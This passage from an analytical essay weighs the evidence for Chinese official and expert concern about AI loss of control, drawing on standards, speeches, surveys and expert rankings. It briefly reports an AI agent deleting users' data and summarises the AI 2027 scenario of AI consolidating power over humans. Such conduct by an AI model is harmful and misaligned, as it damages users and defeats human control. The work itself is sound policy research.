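This objection is weaker against TC260's framework. The committee publishes every version in full, and the principle on preventing loss of control that it added in 2025 is new content regardless of the document's length. The first premise therefore seems fairly safe for the framework and for Concordia AI's monthly count of safety papers, but unproven for Chinese official writing as a whole.

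### What the words refer to

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues that "AI safety" in China is a system of political control. Much of its evidence comes from a national standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. The standard, drafted by TC260, lists 31 risks, and the largest group consists of violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official creed. Developers must test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on forbidden subjects, but fewer than 5% of the acceptable ones. A Fudan University laboratory and a standards institute published sample questions to accompany the standard and classed "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation.

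Anyone who counts *anquan* (safety or security) as a sign of worry about catastrophe has no good answer to this objection. Counts of 失控 (loss of control) are less affected, because the standard mainly covers what chatbots tell their users. In version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 also proposed keeping sensitive data on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of AI training (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Such a rule would not protect the Party from criticism, which suggests that officials had other concerns too.

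Context can sometimes settle the meaning of *anquan* too. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, examined where the Party's July 2024 resolution calls for oversight of AI safety. The resolution, like the official study materials, lists AI among threats to public safety, and it covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that the drafters meant large-scale threats to public safety, but he couldn't tell which ones. An official explainer then mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology".

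Analysts also disagree about when Xi first used 失控 for AI. The Economist's *Why China’s government worries about AI* (2026) reports that early in 2026 he raised the possibility of a technical loss of control over frontier AI, "perhaps for the first time". Arcesati says the January discussion was about future technologies in general, so she dates the first AI-specific mention to July.

Arcesati takes the July mention to be about AI systems misbehaving, but thinks it isn't clear that China's leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. Human control seemed to her to have a broader meaning, preserving people's own judgement and power, in an essay published the day before the speech in the Party's main theory journal. Xi doesn't say in the clause how much harm he expects.

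### Whether the authors mean it

Some of the scientists are very probably sincere in their concern. Andrew Yao began raising AI safety in talks around 2020, well before ChatGPT made the subject popular. A June 2025 Carnegie Endowment study of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of leading experts and institutes, found that its experts "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three people's statements over several years and finds their views reasonable but sometimes "fuzzy". That their views shift and are sometimes unclear suggests they are thinking for themselves rather than following a script.

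Officials are harder to judge. They could have at least four other reasons to use the same words without being concerned, but each reason would produce a different pattern in the texts.

| Explanation for the rise | Pattern that would support it | Pattern that would favour concern |
|---|---|---|
| Authors borrow from foreign reports | The same points in the same order soon after the foreign text, mistakes included | Chinese cases, tests or limits that the foreign text lacks |
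| Officials write for foreign audiences | More mentions in summit speeches and English versions than in domestic texts | Similar warnings in Chinese texts that few foreigners read |
| Officials repeat a leader's formula | Identical wording, bunched in the weeks after a speech | Mentions before the speech, or new measures after it |
| Officials react to one incident | A spike of mentions that name the incident, then a return to the old level | A lasting rise that extends to other kinds of AI |

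Shared mistakes are particularly good evidence of copying. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in the United States published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses humans and may destroy them. Several early Chinese posts gave its length as 76 pages, but it has 71.

Borrowing also explains much of the safety pledge that 17 Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers article by Elmgren, Singer and Guest, the pledge closely mirrors commitments that companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The similar wording could mean that the Chinese companies agree with the foreign ones, or only that they copied the text. The second version, from July 2025, put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, which copying doesn't explain, but DeepSeek didn't sign that version.

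Shanghai AI Lab went further and worked with Concordia AI to test Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks, then published the results. The lab borrowed its evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute but produced its own results. Borrowing doesn't rule out concern, since people usually learn about unfamiliar dangers from others.

The case that China was addressing a foreign audience is strongest for CnAISDA, which had no Chinese-language website when Elmgren and his co-authors wrote. Xi's Shanghai speech also fits, since he gave it to an international audience and used it to offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreigners that they share their worries. Sheehan had raised a similar doubt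 about the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023. The declaration imposed no new duties, and signing it kept China in the international discussions.

But Xi had also warned a domestic audience. On 8 July 2026, nine days before the Shanghai speech, he told China's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Scientists publish warnings in Chinese too. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports a statement that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped draft in London. The statement warns that groups with limited skills could master some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. Xi's speech and the scientists' statement show that warnings about AI aren't meant only for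 foreign audiences. Neither is about AI escaping control, though, so they don't show the same for warnings about 失控.

TC260 published the framework's early mentions in 2024 and 2025, before Xi's speech, so it can't have been repeating him. Many later mentions will come from institutions that are. On 29 July 2026, twelve days after the speech, Jishou University's Party committee put the full text of the speech first on its study agenda. Other institutions may well have done the same, so analysts should report mentions from after 17 July separately.

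Incidents probably explain some of the attention to AI agents in spring 2026. In March, crowds queued in Shenzhen to install an agent called OpenClaw, which then deleted some users' data. Regulators banned it in banks and other sensitive sectors, and within weeks the government asked experts to propose safety standards for agents. In late March, more than a hundred robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, stranding passengers on highways for up to two hours. The joint guidelines that name "operational loss of control" followed in May. These incidents can't explain the frameworks of 2024 and 2025, which came before them.

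A single incident can also cause lasting concern. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (2026) that a Wuhan taxi company complained in June 2024 that robotaxis were taking drivers' livelihoods. A robotaxi then hit a pedestrian, and the subject spread across social media. Several influential policy specialists independently told him that this episode had made officials take job losses from AI seriously. An analyst who dismissed the resulting mentions as a reaction to one event would have missed this change in officials' views.

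### Whether the authors influence decisions

Scientists give the clearest warnings about catastrophe, but they don't run the country. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that Chinese experts can advise within limits the state sets, but can't put independent pressure on it. A government adviser told The Economist that if forced to choose, the Party would put its technological goals above everything else, because winning the AI race is "life or death".

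Sheehan thinks scientists' advice counts for more in China than in the United States, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies and company leaders speak up less. Some wording has clearly passed from expert bodies to Xi. In September 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry called for keeping AI "always under human control". Two years later, Xi put almost the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative. That same month, the committee's chair, Xue Lan, joined Yao and foreign scientists in signing a paper that warned unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. TC260's phrase 防范失控 ("prevent loss of control") seems to have reached Xi in a similar way, since the Chinese text of his Shanghai speech contains the same four characters.

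These cases show that experts can supply leaders with language, but not that the language changed a decision or that the most worried experts have the best access. By August 2024 only one scientist, Gao Wen, had led a Politburo study session on AI. He had co-written a 2021 paper on how AGI could end in catastrophe, but at the Shanghai conference in July 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility. At the same conference, Yao and Zhou Bowen, who had just become head of Shanghai AI Lab, argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

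### What silence shows

Inferring little concern from few mentions is at least as risky. Wang attributes the quietness of China's AI debate to "control, not consent". Censors have removed articles that called for access to foreign AI tools or warned about falling quality in creative work. Complaints about scams and lost jobs still appear, especially when writers present them as questions of responsible governance. Silence on a subject is therefore better evidence of indifference when censors usually tolerate that subject.

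Early Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* shows how selectively topics can be left out. In the scenario, American and Chinese laboratories race each other, Chinese spies steal an American model, and AI systems on both sides may turn against people. The most prominent Chinese article appeared on Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream news sites, within a day or so of the scenario's publication. Its timeline dropped everything about China but kept the AI that consolidates power and leaves humans "only a few months" in control. This omission would have had almost no effect on a count of loss-of-control terms, but it would have made a count of references to a race between the two countries far too low.

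Less prominent writers kept more of the original. A post on a site for programmers, labelled as science fiction, retold the race, the theft and even the part about Taiwan, but it had only 24 views two weeks later. One blogger covered the race in detail but called China 东大 (roughly "East Big"), which a search for the country's name would miss. The pattern looks like self-censorship, since the original website remained accessible in China.

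The fact that the government didn't block the site is weak evidence that the leadership wasn't worried about AGI. Few people were reading about the scenario, and censors tend to concentrate on material that could mobilise a crowd. If leaders did come to see AGI as a matter of national security, they might block more foreign forecasts and tighten control of Chinese ones, and mentions would then fall as concern rose.

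Something similar may already be happening with jobs. Sheehan thinks the Party now also worries about people's anxiety over losing work to AI, and state media have been trying to calm it. *Science and Technology Daily* ran an article headlined "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". Sheehan also reports a rumour that Vice-Premier He Lifeng commissioned a study of AI and employment. If the study exists, its results have not been made public, so a search of published texts could not find them.

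Each cause of silence needs a different check:

- **Censorship:** Compare tightly controlled outlets with looser ones. If blogs discuss a danger that newspapers omit, censorship is likelier than indifference.
- **Another vocabulary:** Read passages on neighbouring subjects. Xi's "double-edged sword" contains no loss-of-control term.
- **Secrecy:** Look for actions, such as new offices, budgets or rules, because the texts may never appear.

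### The convergence debate

In 2024 Sheehan found "mounting evidence" that China shares Western scientists' concern about extreme risks from AI, based on research papers, public statements and government documents. He thought the concern had started among elite scientists and was gaining some support among top policymakers. He acknowledged weaknesses in the evidence, including the ambiguity of *anquan* and the mixed signals after the 2024 resolution.

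Alex Colville of the China Media Project called this kind of conclusion "imagined convergence" in July 2025. He named Sheehan, Scott Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that China cares about "the same safety risks as us". Colville pointed out that 10 of the 17 companies behind the December 2024 pledge had also contributed to the standard with the 31 risks. He thought they probably understood "AI safety" in the pledge as the standard does, with political security first. He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none, and the third added praise for the government's work.

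The chatbot test shows that censorship works, which nobody in this debate denies. Officials could want censored chatbots and also fear losing control of AI, so the test can't rule out that fear. The companies' double role is better evidence, but it supports both sides. If the companies copied the pledge from the Seoul text, they copied language about severe risks, and we don't know which meaning they intended.

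Much of the disagreement is about what "share" means. Sheehan is right if it means that some influential people in China also worry about catastrophe. Colville and ASPI have the better case if it means that the Chinese state gives catastrophe the same priority as foreign safety researchers do, because political content comes first in the rules that companies have to follow. But ASPI goes too far in treating political conformity as the definition of AI safety in China, since that definition excludes TC260's passages on weapons and loss of control. Officials may take a danger seriously and still expect to manage it. According to the summary above Channel NewsAsia's version of the Reuters article, Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology".

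Elmgren and his co-authors avoid most of the argument about meaning by asking whether institutions have followed the words. In October 2025, they concluded that China had the experts and the ambition but had taken little substantive action on dangers of global scale.

### Surveys and rankings

Asking people directly avoids the problems of counting words but has its own problems. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua between 18 and 20 April 2024. They recruited participants through online forums open only to each university's current students and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each.

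| Statement or proposal | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% |
| Developers worldwide should pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

The students also ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last in a similar list, so the result isn't peculiar to China. But when Corvino and Li asked which AI risks worried the students most, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes. How concerned the students seem therefore depends on whether the alternatives are other causes of extinction, such as nuclear war, or other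 AI risks, such as misinformation.

Students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have made some of them cautious. But their top answer on AI risks was surveillance or loss of privacy, with 27% of first-place votes. That answer is awkward to give in China, so fear of the authorities probably doesn't fully explain the results.

Concordia AI's monthly count of safety papers had more than doubled by the time Corvino and Li surveyed students at two leading universities, but most of the students were not worried about a threat to humanity. Both findings can be true, because a few dozen research groups can produce all those papers. But the paper count is a poor guide to opinion among educated people in general. Corvino and Li ran the survey only once, so it can't show whether concern grew.

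Sheehan has the only repeated measure of concern among people close to policy. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, he asked roughly 12 Chinese specialists who inform regulation and company policy to rank AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. Jobs rose from sixth of seven in 2024 to second in 2026, virtually tied with misinformation. Both were far ahead of every other risk on the 2026 list, including catastrophic risk, which was therefore third at best.

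Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific" and warns that the rankings may not reflect deeply held beliefs. The rankings also show only relative concern, so the specialists could have become more worried about catastrophe without ranking it higher if their worry about jobs grew faster.

Even so, the rankings offer a rare check on the texts. Between versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework, TC260 replaced vague language on employment with a warning of a "significant decline" in demand for traditional labour, and the specialists also became more concerned about jobs. TC260 strengthened its language on loss of control too, but the rankings don't show that concern about it grew. An analyst with only the framework would have seen two growing concerns and could not have known that one was much more pressing.

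Polls suggest that the Chinese public is optimistic about AI. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. A KPMG survey of 47 countries, which Wang cites, put the figures at 69% and 35%. *China's Last Bus* warns that optimism and fear can look the same from outside, especially among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. The Economist reports that the share of Chinese workers who worry about AI replacing them rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. People can expect AI to help the country and still expect to lose their jobs to it. None of these polls is about catastrophe.

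### Institutions, money and duties

In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching whether China would create or strengthen institutions for frontier AI safety. He wrote that the strongest signal would be a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. CnAISDA appeared six months later, in February 2025, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, confirmed that it had government backing. But according to AI Frontiers, by October it had no dedicated staff or budget. It mainly represented China abroad and wasn't set up to test models itself. China therefore has the kind of institution Sheehan described, but it only partly meets his test.

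There is less evidence about spending. In August 2024 Corvino and Li found that the state had not yet made major investments in safety research through its science foundation or pilot projects. In the paper they signed in 2023, Yao and Xue had called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, though compliance was patchy in other countries too.

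Binding requirements on companies match the term counts least closely. The tests that companies must pass before launching a model prioritize political content, while officials have relied on the voluntary framework and on guidelines to address loss of control. Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but Reuters doesn't report that they have to. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

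Chinese rules often start vague and harden over several years, so the lack of a duty in 2026 isn't strong evidence that officials don't care. A requirement to label AI-generated content first appeared in a regulation in autumn 2021, and regulators didn't settle the details until autumn 2025. On the same timetable, the loss-of-control warning TC260 first published in September 2024 would become a detailed, enforceable rule in about 2028.
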